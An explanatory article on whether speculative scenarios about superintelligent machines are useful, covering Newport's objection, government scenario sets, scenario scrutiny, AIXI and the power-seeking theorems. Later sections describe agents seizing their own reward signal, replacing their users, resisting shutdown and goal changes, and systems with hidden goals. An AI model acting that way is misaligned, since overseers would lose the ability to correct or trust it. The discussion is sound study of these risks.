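# Are Speculative Scenarios About Superintelligent Machines Useful?

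## What the dispute is about

Speculative scenarios about superintelligent machines describe how machines far more capable than humans might come to exist and what might follow. Scientists and philosophers have written them since at least the 1960s, ranging from a page of abstract argument to long narratives such as AI 2027, published in 2025. Nobody has built such a machine or knows what sort of computing system it would be. Critics argue that writing about one in detail treats an unexplained invention as though it were already on its way. Defenders argue that people can work out some of the consequences without knowing the design, and may have too little time to prepare if they wait until the design is known.

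### Terms

A scenario describes events that could happen, whether or not its author thinks them likely. For example, a laboratory might ask a machine to design its own successor, the successor might design another, and soon no engineer could follow the designs.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date, that others can check later. The British mathematician I. J. Good made one in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century. The century ended without one. Nobody can show that the laboratory story is wrong in this way, because it doesn't give a probability or a date.

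A superintelligence is a machine that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A machine that did mathematics, negotiated and ran experiments better than anyone alive would qualify. A chess engine does not qualify because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014), champion-level chess programs are built around a special-purpose algorithm and can only play chess. In an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he also ruled out companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

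A machine's computational form is its architecture, the way people train or program it, and the hardware it runs on. A chess program with hand-written search rules and a neural network that learned chess from examples might choose the same move, but they have different computational forms. Definitions of superintelligence usually concern only performance. Bostrom's 1998 definition would cover a digital computer, a group of networked computers or even cultured brain tissue.

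Grounding is the support that a claim about future machines gets from existing systems that people can test. One such claim is that a very capable machine would find strategies its makers had not foreseen. This has some grounding in Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. As Bostrom recounts, Eurisko won the US championship of a naval war game in 1981 and 1982 with fleets so unorthodox that the organisers changed the rules to block them. The grounding is partial because a war game with set rules is much simpler than the real world.

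### Two starting points

Good and Bostrom reasoned about superintelligent machines before today's language models existed. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

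He was tentative about the design and offered no blueprint. He assumed a machine with a vast artificial neural network, a web of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. The units would work in parallel, and the machine would learn from reward and punishment much as a child does. He suggested linking the artificial neurons by miniature radio. He declined to guess at the principles of later machines, since ultraintelligent machines would design those.

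He argued for parallel working by comparing computers with the brain. The human cortex, on his figures, has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and far more of it works at once than in any computer of his day. He expected computers to become perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel". He added that brain cells are unreliable, so the brain may perform many more operations than a machine with reliable parts would need. His argument for an intelligence explosion uses none of this. It rests on what the machine can do, so it would be unchanged if the radio neurons turned out to be a bad idea.

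Good also defended speculation as a method. He wrote that design proceeds by successive approximation and that the share of speculation has to be highest at the start. The machine would not reach the drawing board until "many people have talked big, and others have built small".

Bostrom quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion half a century later and made it the starting point of a book. He did not commit to one design. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online study guide to the book, lists the five routes he considered: artificial intelligence, emulation of a whole human brain in software, improvements to human biology, links between brains and computers, and networks or organisations of people. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation the same year, he wrote that nobody knows which path will lead to superintelligence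 first.

His survey of the field in 2014 treats neural networks as one technique among many, alongside decision trees and programs that imitate evolution. Nearly every system then in use was narrow, meaning it did one kind of task. He also reported a common view at the time that a machine able to understand ordinary language as well as an adult would already have general human-level intelligence or be very close to it. Language models have since led people to dispute that view.

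### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network that produces text, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most current models use an architecture called the transformer, which processes each piece of a text using information from the pieces before it. Engineers split an enormous amount of text into short pieces, or tokens, and train the network to assign a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. If the network gave the true next token a probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*, which is about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01 and about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. Software then calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts text well and has acquired grammar, many facts and some capacity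 to solve problems. Further training turns this predictor into an assistant. People rate sample answers, programs check solutions to coding and mathematics problems, and software adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. When someone types a question, the finished model generates its reply one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a web browser and let it work through many steps, an arrangement called an agent.

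"Current computational forms" therefore means large networks, mostly transformers, that learn first from text and then from feedback, and that run on many specialised chips in data centres. It is an open question whether a superintelligence would have this form, a modified version of it, or an unrelated one.

### Newport's objection

In late 2025, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology for a general audience, argued against speculation about superintelligent machines in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*. He was responding to an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky explained why such machines would be disastrous, but Newport complains that he never argued that anyone will succeed in building them.

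Newport asks readers to picture a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour discussing how best to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The other scientists would interrupt to ask why he is so sure anyone will soon bring dinosaurs back. If he could offer only extrapolation and a feeling that genetics is moving fast, they would laugh him out of the room.

Newport expects to be answered with Good's argument that people need only build a machine slightly smarter than themselves, and it will do the rest. He calls this a sleight of hand because it skips the hardest step. He writes that nobody knows how to make present systems anywhere near powerful enough to build new, cutting-edge computer systems on their own. As evidence, he says that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond simple demonstration programs. That observation was about the models of 2025 and will become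 outdated as models change, but his request for an account of the missing step does not depend on it.

Newport also offers a history of how the step was left out. He says writers on existential risk first asked what would happen if a machine like this existed. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, he says, many of them began to ask what will happen when it exists, though nobody had given an argument to justify the change. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had earlier criticised a similar shift, the "if-and-then" syndrome. Newport presents his history as his own best reading of events and gives no survey or textual study to support it.

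### Nielsen's reply

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen answers a related type of objection. He published it about a year before Newport's post, so he was not replying to Newport himself. He defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can rapidly learn to perform far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. He excludes tasks where "better" has no clear meaning and tasks where humans are already near the best possible performance, such as noughts and crosses. He says he is not implying anything about how close today's language models are to general intelligence.

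When people make a claim about a machine that meets such a definition, others often answer "But LLMs can't do this", meaning large language models. Nielsen compares this to refuting a claim about rockets by discussing the properties of bicycles. The limits of language models don't refute a claim about a machine that has the abilities they lack. A commenter on Newport's post makes a similar point. He works on the safety of superintelligence and doubts that language models lead to it, but he expects researchers to look for another approach if this one stalls.

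Nielsen treats the demand for detail as reasonable. He notes that the physicists who warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons made specific claims about which materials would split and how a runaway reaction would follow. But he thinks an equally detailed case about the dangers of superintelligence is inherently hard to make, because any route to disaster that a person can describe in full can be found without superhuman intelligence. He also accepts that readers who think general machine intelligence is many decades away will find many of his concerns less pressing.

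Newport and Nielsen are mostly arguing about different claims. Nielsen defends conditional claims, such as "if a machine could do this, then that would follow", against objections based on machines that cannot do it. Newport wants a reason to believe that the condition will ever hold. A reader can agree that we learn nothing about rockets from bicycles and still ask who is building a rocket. The commenter under Newport's post contests the dinosaur comparison by addressing that question. He says a lecture on fences would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus and disagreed mainly about how many years it would take. Whether the comparison holds therefore depends on how close such machines are and how hard people are trying to build them.

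### Possible, probable, useful

Much of the dispute arises because people don't separate the questions of whether a scenario is possible, whether it is probable, and whether writing it is useful.

A scenario is possible if nothing we know rules it out. The usual argument that superintelligence is possible starts from the brain. Human brains are physical, so some physical process produces human intelligence, and a machine that ran an equivalent process faster and on a larger scale would be more intelligent than humans. "Possible" can also mean only that a scenario is conceivable. Superintelligence is possible in this weaker sense because of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Bostrom mentions in his Conversation article. AIXI would be superintelligent if anyone could run it, but that would take a physically impossible amount of computing power, so it leaves open whether anyone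 could build a working superintelligent program.

Knowing that superintelligence is possible helps little in predicting when it will arrive. Another reader of Newport's post observes that mind reading should also be possible in principle, because the brain is physical, but doubts that we are anywhere near it. Estimating the probability of superintelligence by a given date takes other evidence, such as trends, expert opinion and the record of past predictions. Bostrom reports surveys on when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He warns that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative, and he thinks the respondents put too little weight on late dates. He also notes that since the 1940s the expected date had receded by about a year every year. Newport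 mostly argues that nobody has shown superintelligence to be near, and he does not claim that it is impossible.

Whether a scenario is useful depends on what somebody can do with it. Its probability matters, but a low probability does not settle the question. Bostrom holds that people should examine an intelligence explosion with the utmost seriousness even if its probability were known to be only moderately small, because so much would be at stake. This is expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million lives counts as an expected loss of a thousand lives. This calculation justifies effort only if the effort would reduce the loss and the probability is more than a guess. It also leaves out what else the same people could have been doing. Newport closes with this complaint, saying that there are real problems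 to tackle in the meantime.

Speculation can also be useful outside its main subject. Good hoped that his theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning would contribute to psychology even if the first ultraintelligent machine contained no large neural network.

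## Deciding what a scenario is for

Nobody can judge a scenario without knowing what its author wants it to do. A government department may want to know which futures to prepare for, while an investor may want to know when something will happen, and a scenario that helps one can be useless to the other. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common division into three types: predictive scenarios about what will happen, explorative ones about what can happen, and normative ones about how to reach a chosen target. For scenarios about superintelligent machines, it helps to distinguish five purposes: exploring a range of futures, testing a plan, raising research questions, forecasting, and persuading.

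### Five jobs

People explore a range of futures so that fewer things will surprise them. They need several stories that differ in ways that matter, and the set succeeds if it covers futures its readers had not prepared for. Each story has to be plausible but doesn't have to be probable. A story is plausible if its events fit together and the people and institutions in it behave in believable ways.

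A story written to test a plan succeeds when it exposes a fault and the planner acts on it. The story can be improbable if the possible loss is large. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, make this point with defence planning. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, or for an attack like that of 11 September 2001, even if they think it unlikely. Probability still matters, because a fault that appears only in a very contrived story may not be worth fixing.

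A scenario's probability matters least when its purpose is to raise research questions. Such a scenario succeeds if it leads to a question that somebody can start working on now, preferably one whose answer would be worth having even if the scenario never came true.

Forecasting is the one use of scenarios that requires probabilities. A forecaster succeeds by being accurate, which means that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Checking this takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They point out that nobody has such a record for AGI, because no such system has arrived.

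A scenario written to persuade succeeds when readers change their minds or act. An improbable story can do this too, so a scenario's influence is not evidence that it is right. Readers need to know how likely the author thinks the events are, or that the author has no estimate. Sets of scenarios meant to explore possible futures can also persuade, because someone chose which futures to include.

One text may have several of these purposes. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* described the group's earlier story, AI 2027, as a descriptive forecast. Sarma and colleagues call AI 2027 a scenario exercise, and note that its authors have since moved their median estimates towards 2030. That revision counts against AI 2027 as a forecast, but it matters much less to a reader who used the story to think about how two governments might behave in a race.

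### A set of contrasting scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a set of stories for exploring the future and testing policies. It updates a set the office made in 2023.

The office began with what it calls critical uncertainties, which are factors that will strongly influence the future of AI and that nobody can yet settle. It chose six:

- how capable AI becomes
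- who develops it and who has access to it
- whether it remains secure and under control
- how widely people adopt it
- how many jobs it displaces
- how far countries cooperate.

It then gave each uncertainty a scale from 1 to 5, with plausible extremes for 2030 at the ends. For capability, even a 1 means systems substantially better than today's, though they struggle with long, open-ended tasks. A 5 means systems that outperform experts in nearly all cognitive abilities.

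These scales allow far too many combinations to write up. Even if each of the six uncertainties could take only its two end values, there would be 64. The 2023 set had five uncertainties and so 32 combinations. The office compared each outcome with every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent. This left 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. For the 2026 set, the office kept the general method, rewrote all the stories and added one with new themes, Augmented Growth.

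| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Adoption is limited, the economy gains little, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Openly available models nearly match the best closed ones, and security measures struggle |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, and many new jobs appear |
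| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Many workers lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Countries race each other, neglect safety, and face systems with hidden goals |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier show why the office varied other factors as well as capability. Both scenarios score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2, because in Open Frontier many more people have strong models and attackers generally outpace defenders. A planner who watched only capability would prepare for both in the same way.

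Take-Off is the only story about machines close to superintelligence. It says little about their design but assumes that people train them, since the machines pick up their hidden goals during training.

The office left out anything the UK government might do in response. If a story already contained a successful new law, officials could not use it to find out what difference the law would make. Readers should therefore take a story such as Take-Off as a description of what might happen if the UK government did nothing new, rather than what the office expects to happen.

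To test a policy, officials place it in each story and ask, in the office's words, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" For example, a hypothetical scheme that retrains displaced office workers for other office jobs might cope in Slow Burn, where AI mainly displaces people in junior roles, and might do well in Augmented Growth, which has many new roles to retrain for. In Transformation Economy, AI can automate most tasks that a remote worker could do, so the scheme would be preparing people for jobs that are also disappearing. Officials would then know that the scheme depends on other office jobs being available. They could add income support, or decide which early signs would lead them to change course.

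They can learn this without knowing how probable Transformation Economy is, and the office does not estimate the likelihood of any scenario. But they would need some estimate of its probability to decide how much to spend preparing for it.

Testing against five stories can also miss a problem that would appear in a sixth. The office says its stories generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used, but accepts that access, laws or organisational habits could keep adoption low even for very capable systems. It reports that departments across government have used the 2023 set to stress-test policies. This is evidence of demand for the scenarios, but it doesn't show whether the policies improved.

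Other authors have built simpler sets of scenarios. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, starts with two main variables: whether AI-run research brings rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. It presents five scenarios with two endings each and lists the assumptions behind each scenario, so readers who disagree can identify which ones they dispute.

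In the scenario called Plateau, developers run short of good training data and investors lose interest. A leading company then gambles on one enormous training run. In one ending, the run brings modest gains, and the industry focuses on making useful products. In the other, it succeeds, and a rival releases a similar model openly. A research collective removes its safeguards, and hackers use it. The endings share everything up to the training run, so readers can see how much depends on its result.

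### Scenario scrutiny

Scenario scrutiny begins with a plan, whereas contrasting scenarios describe the world first and bring in a plan afterwards. The AI Futures Project asks people who propose a policy for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which that policy makes the world better. If they cannot, the policy probably has a serious weakness.

A scenario writer adds events one at a time and asks after each, "what happens next?" This forces the writer to answer questions that slogans leave open. Many American strategies, for example, aim to beat China to AGI, and the AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It might sabotage Chinese projects, license the technology to China, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. A scenario writer has to choose among these to continue the story.

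The writer also asks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given its limits and what the others are doing. If a company in the story could gain by breaking a promise, the writer must either let it do so or explain why it doesn't. A reader of the proposal objects that governments often act on ego or whim, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. This is a good reason not to assume that leaders calculate carefully, but the method can allow for it. The AI Futures Project accepts that actors sometimes fail to follow their interests and asks only that the story explain why.

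The writer then tests the remaining assumptions by asking "what if?" questions. For example, what if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator, or what if controlling the machines is much harder than expected?

The AI Futures Project found a fault in one of its own plans while writing a story about what the US government should do. It wanted the story to show the United States and China agreeing to pause development before either had a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs better than the best human engineers.

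The trouble appears after both sides sign. Each would like the other to stop while it continues in secret. A simple calculation, which is not part of the original example, shows how this affects the agreement. Suppose that cheating brings a gain *G* if it goes unnoticed and a cost *C* if the other side detects it, and that the chance of detection is *q*. On average, cheating pays when

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qC*, or equivalently *q* < *G*/(*G* + *C*).

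If the gain from cheating is three times the penalty for being caught, each side needs more than a 75% chance (*q*) of detecting the other's cheating for the pause to hold. With no means of detection, *q* is close to zero and cheating is the better choice almost regardless of the penalty.

The authors realised that a robust agreement would be much harder to reach without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They then added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. They say this also changed their current policy priorities. Someone can work on verification today without knowing whether the two countries will ever agree to a pause.

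The example does depend partly on the hardware a machine needs. Inspectors may be able to find large data centres full of specialised chips. If a dangerous machine could run on a few ordinary computers, inspectors would need very different tools, and a pause might be impossible to verify.

Testing a policy against a scenario can also show that a reasonable policy misses the problem its supporters have in mind. In AI 2027, the leading American company has a system that speeds up its research fiftyfold but may not be aligned, meaning it may not have the goals its makers intended. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company can continue and risk losing control of the system, or stop and give up its lead. A law making AI companies liable for harm would do little to change that choice. The AI Futures Project accepts that such a law might still help against people who misuse AI, or as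 one part of a larger package. It considers the test most useful for plans that claim to deal with the whole problem.

The paper acknowledges several drawbacks of scenarios. A story follows one path and doesn't show which parts its author is confident about, so readers may argue over details that don't affect the conclusion. It takes longer to read than a list of principles, which is a problem for busy officials. Writing one can also make authors more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. The paper says the biggest risk is perhaps anchoring too much on a single story, since people tend to think events are more likely when they can easily imagine them. It recommends footnotes and supplements, a short list of the main ideas, outside reviewers, and several scenarios with different starting conditions.

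Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. The AI Futures Project compares the test to requiring a blueprint from every firm that bids for a building contract. A blueprint helps to expose unrealistic bids, but having one is not enough to win the contract. The evidence for the method is also limited. The verification example is a change to a real plan, but the planners reported it themselves and offer no comparison with plans that experts reviewed in other ways.

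### How computing researchers choose their methods

Researchers have used scenarios for much more than government policy. Barnett and colleagues searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore the future of emerging technologies. They started with 555 records and kept 59 papers, 21 of them mainly about AI.

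They grouped the papers by the aims their authors gave, and none of the groups consists of forecasts. In 22 papers, the main aim was to learn what the people affected by a technology need and value. In another 12 it was to help marginalised groups imagine technologies of their own, in 10 to provoke ethical reflection, in 10 to look for threats, and in 5 to explore reactions to novel devices.

Researchers' methods often varied with their aims. Those who wanted opinions usually wrote the scenarios themselves and asked other people to respond. Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 papers with the least participation. Non-experts wrote all the scenarios in the five papers where participants had full control. In one study, journalists played through a Dungeons & Dragons-style story, which helped researchers understand how the journalists saw a possible tool for identifying deepfakes.

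Custom may also have shaped these choices. The papers use six names for the method, and 11 of the 12 papers on marginalised groups call it "speculative design". Barnett and colleagues warn that researchers who know only one name can miss relevant work that uses another.

The usual justification is that a short story lets people without technical training understand a complicated technology well enough to form an opinion about it. This is a good reason to use stories for collecting opinions, but not for predicting what will happen. Barnett and colleagues classified the scenarios' aims but did not measure whether the scenarios achieved them. They also excluded entirely fictional technologies, so their findings apply only loosely to superintelligence.

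### What stories add to trend lines

Forecasters often extend a steady growth trend into the future. For example, the research organisation METR estimates the length of tasks that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human professional. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, with signs of faster growth more recently. At the seven-month rate, a one-hour limit would become an eight-hour limit after three doublings, or 21 months.

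The calculation works only while the trend continues, so it cannot predict a breakthrough that makes progress much faster or an obstacle that stops it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that scenario planning, simulations and structured speculation, including science fiction, may be especially useful for thinking about such breaks. In Slow Burn, for instance, progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing power, current architectures and specialised data. In Open Frontier, it slows because conflict disrupts supply chains. Unlike the calculation, both scenarios give officials a cause to watch for.

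As evidence, Sarma and colleagues say that fiction explored cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy before they became real. These striking successes show that fiction can anticipate a sudden change, but without a count of the fictional technologies that never appeared, they don't show how often it does. The review is also a broad synthesis rather than a systematic one, and language models drafted most of its prose under human direction and checking.

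Stories and trend lines can support each other. Sarma and colleagues want planners to choose observable signs that would make them reconsider a scenario. For example, planners who had assumed slow progress should revise that assumption if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. The review warns against tying automatic responses to these signs, because it is hard to specify in advance what they would mean.

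People disagree about how far to trust a long chain of events. Supporters of detailed scenarios say the detail forces critics to identify the step they find implausible. Sceptics reply that a series of plausible steps can still add up to an implausible whole. This objection is strongest when someone uses the whole chain as a forecast, and much weaker when the scenario is used as a test and reveals one missing piece, such as verification technology.

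### Choosing a method

Before writing, an author can take these steps:

1. Write down who will use the scenario and what they will decide or investigate with it. If nobody will, the aim is probably to persuade, and the author should say so.
2. If there is no plan yet, write a set of contrasting scenarios. Choose uncertainties that are both important and unsettled, and leave out the response that the users control.
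3. If there is a plan, write a story in which it works. Ask what happens next and whether each actor is following its incentives. Then try the revised plan in several contrasting scenarios.
4. If the aim is to find research questions, continue the story until it requires something that nobody knows or has built. Check whether anyone could start work on it now.
5. If the users need a date or a probability, make a forecast that others can check. Use stories to look for events that could break the trend.
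6. If the aim is to persuade, list the assumptions and say how probable the events are, or that there is no estimate.
7. Decide in advance what would count as failure, such as a set of stories that all recommend the same action for the same reason, or a test that changes nothing in a plan its author already liked.

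## Reasoning about a machine whose design is unknown

Anyone writing a scenario about a superintelligence eventually has to say what the machine does, without knowing its design. Authors do this in three ways. Some work out what known laws or theorems imply about machines that nobody can yet build. Some argue only from the goals a machine might have. Others assume that future machines will resemble present ones. These approaches depend on different assumptions, so a discovery that invalidates one may not affect the others.

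### Exploratory engineering

In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the laws of physics would allow someone to write the entire Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin. Nobody had the tools to do it, but he could still show that it was possible. Eric Drexler, who wrote about molecular-scale machines, later named this kind of work exploratory engineering. In 2007, Israeli scientists printed the whole Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead.

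*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) applies the idea to intelligent machines. Engineers usually check an AI system by proving things about it or testing it, and both methods require a particular system. The paper proposes studying classes of possible machines through a mathematical structure that every member of the class shares. It compares this with Alan Turing's work in the 1930s on what computers could and could not do, which came several years before anyone built one. Since the 1980s, researchers have also been writing algorithms for quantum computers that they cannot yet build.

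These are all successes, and Muehlhauser and Hibbard don't count the failures. They also admit to stretching Drexler's term. Feynman's conclusion rested on laws that every device must obey, but a conclusion about a mathematical model of a machine applies only to machines that fit the model, and a future machine might not fit it.

### AIXI

Muehlhauser and Hibbard relied on models inspired by AIXI, the ideal agent that Bostrom uses to show that superintelligence is conceivable. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, not just a language model connected to tools. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed AIXI to maximise its reward, a number it receives after each action.

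AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes, and discards those that contradict its observations so far. It treats shorter programs as more likely. For each plan it could follow, it works out how much reward the plan would bring under each remaining program, then adds up the results, giving more weight to the likelier programs. It takes the first step of the best plan, observes what happens, and repeats the process. In symbols,

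chosen plan = arg max over *p* of Σ 2^(−*L*(*q*)) × *V*(*p*, *q*)

"Arg max over *p*" means the plan *p* that makes the rest of the expression as large as possible. The sum runs over every program *q* that fits the observations. *L*(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits, and *V*(*p*, *q*) is the total reward that plan *p* would bring up to some final step if program *q* were generating the world.

Suppose that only two programs fit AIXI's observations, one 10 bits long and one 12 bits long. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the shorter one counts four times as much. One plan would bring 5 units of reward under the shorter program and none under the longer one, for a relative score of 4 × 5 + 0 = 20. Another would bring 3 units under the shorter program and 10 under the longer one, for a score of 4 × 3 + 10 = 22. AIXI would choose the second plan because its score is higher, even though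 the first would bring more reward under the more probable program.

Nobody can build AIXI, even with an enormous computer. It would have to check infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell whether a program will produce its next output or run forever. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore exclude the original model from exploratory engineering and use versions that a computer could in principle run because they assume the world contains a finite amount of information. Researchers have made a rough approximation of AIXI that plays Pac-Man and other simple games, but some experts doubt that this is a promising route to human-level AI.

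### Agents that seize their own reward

AIXI's formula counts only the reward signal that reaches the agent. It has no term for whether the agent did the job the reward was meant to encourage.

Suppose an agent can receive at most 1 unit of reward per step, and doing its job brings 0.6 on average. It could instead spend 50 steps, with no reward, gaining control of the device that sends the reward signal, and then give itself 1 unit per step. Over *m* steps, doing its job brings 0.6*m* and seizing the device brings *m* − 50, so seizing the device brings more reward when *m* is greater than 125. If doing its job brings less than the maximum on average, taking control brings more reward over a long enough period.

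In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take direct control of their inputs in this way. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare these agents to laboratory rats in the 1950s, which pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains and stopped eating. Also in 2011, Daniel Dewey argued that an agent that gets its rewards from human users would try to replace those users with a mechanism that delivers rewards more reliably.

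All of this depends on the agent maximising a signal from outside, planning far enough ahead, and being able to reach the source of the signal, but not on whether it runs on silicon chips or brain tissue. Hibbard showed in 2012 that an agent can avoid the problem if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and judges outcomes using its own model of the world instead of an incoming reward. A cleaning robot of this kind would gain nothing by covering its camera, because its model would still represent the room as dirty. Dewey proposed another remedy, an agent that learns what its users value from evidence about their preferences.

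Researchers can therefore use the model to identify a design feature that causes trouble and to find alternatives to study. The model does not show whether a trained neural network would pursue its reward signal in this way, because that depends on which goals training produces, and researchers have to find that out by experiment.

### Starting from what a machine can do

Another form of exploratory engineering assumes a level of ability for the machine but no particular design. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, discuss the claim that, within a few years of automating AI research, machines would develop molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. They think people have studied closely how capable the machines might be but have barely looked at how difficult the technologies are. They want researchers to map a plausible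 engineering route to one technology, state their assumptions about AI, and then vary them.

For example, suppose a device needs two years of design work and three years of physical experiments. If machines did the design work a hundred times faster, it would take about a week, but the experiments would still take three years. An author who assumed that everything speeds up a hundredfold would expect the device in under three weeks. Denain and Ho can think of only one public example of such work, Damon Binder's study of energy production. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

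Scenarios about machines with expert-level abilities can set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could achieve, even if nobody can predict what it will do. If a billion machines, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, could build nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter machines could too, even if nobody understands how they think. This assumes that the smarter machines are as numerous and as fast, and have the same laboratories. If they cost far more to run, there might be only a thousand of them. If the expert-level machines couldn't build nanotechnology, the smarter ones still might, because they might find a route that human experts would miss. A lower bound on ability also doesn't show what the machines would choose to build.

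### Arguing from goals alone

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives three ways to predict what a superintelligent machine would do. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it may keep that person's motives. If we don't know its goal or motives, we can ask which means would be useful for almost any goal.

He thought we might need this last method because he believed that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. A machine could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Even without a fear of death, it would have a reason to stay switched on, since it cannot count sand when it is off. It would also have a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a machine with a different goal would probably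 stop counting.

Bostrom argued that some means would improve the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. This idea is called instrumental convergence. His examples include acquiring resources, developing better technology and improving one's own thinking.

He allowed for exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others check that it had, so that they would make deals with it. It might also drop part of a complicated goal if that part isn't worth the storage it takes up. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further and argues that rational pursuit of a goal doesn't require an agent to preserve that goal.

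The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal realization: some means would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

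Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. J. Dmitri Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take a great deal of time and he might fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, partly because it may care at least a little about their people.

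Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire money or technology with far fewer drawbacks than humans face. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the machine's desires. His answer is only partly convincing, because delay and the risk of failure are drawbacks for many different goals, and a more capable machine should face less of both. But Thorstad's reason for not robbing the bank is that he cares about something else, and making the robbery easier wouldn't change that.

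### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace part of this argument with a proof. Their theorems, which reached their published form in 2021, rest on these assumptions:

1. The world is a finite Markov decision process. It has a limited number of states, and the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action.
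2. Each state carries a reward, and the agent always acts in the way that collects the most reward. A reward *t* steps away may count for less, in which case it is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a number below 1.
3. "Most" goals means most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states, with every shuffle counted equally.
4. The options that one action leads to include a copy of the options that another leads to, once someone relabels the states.

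They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state *s*,

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for starting in *s*, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent has no control over it. E is the average over the rewards the states might have. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

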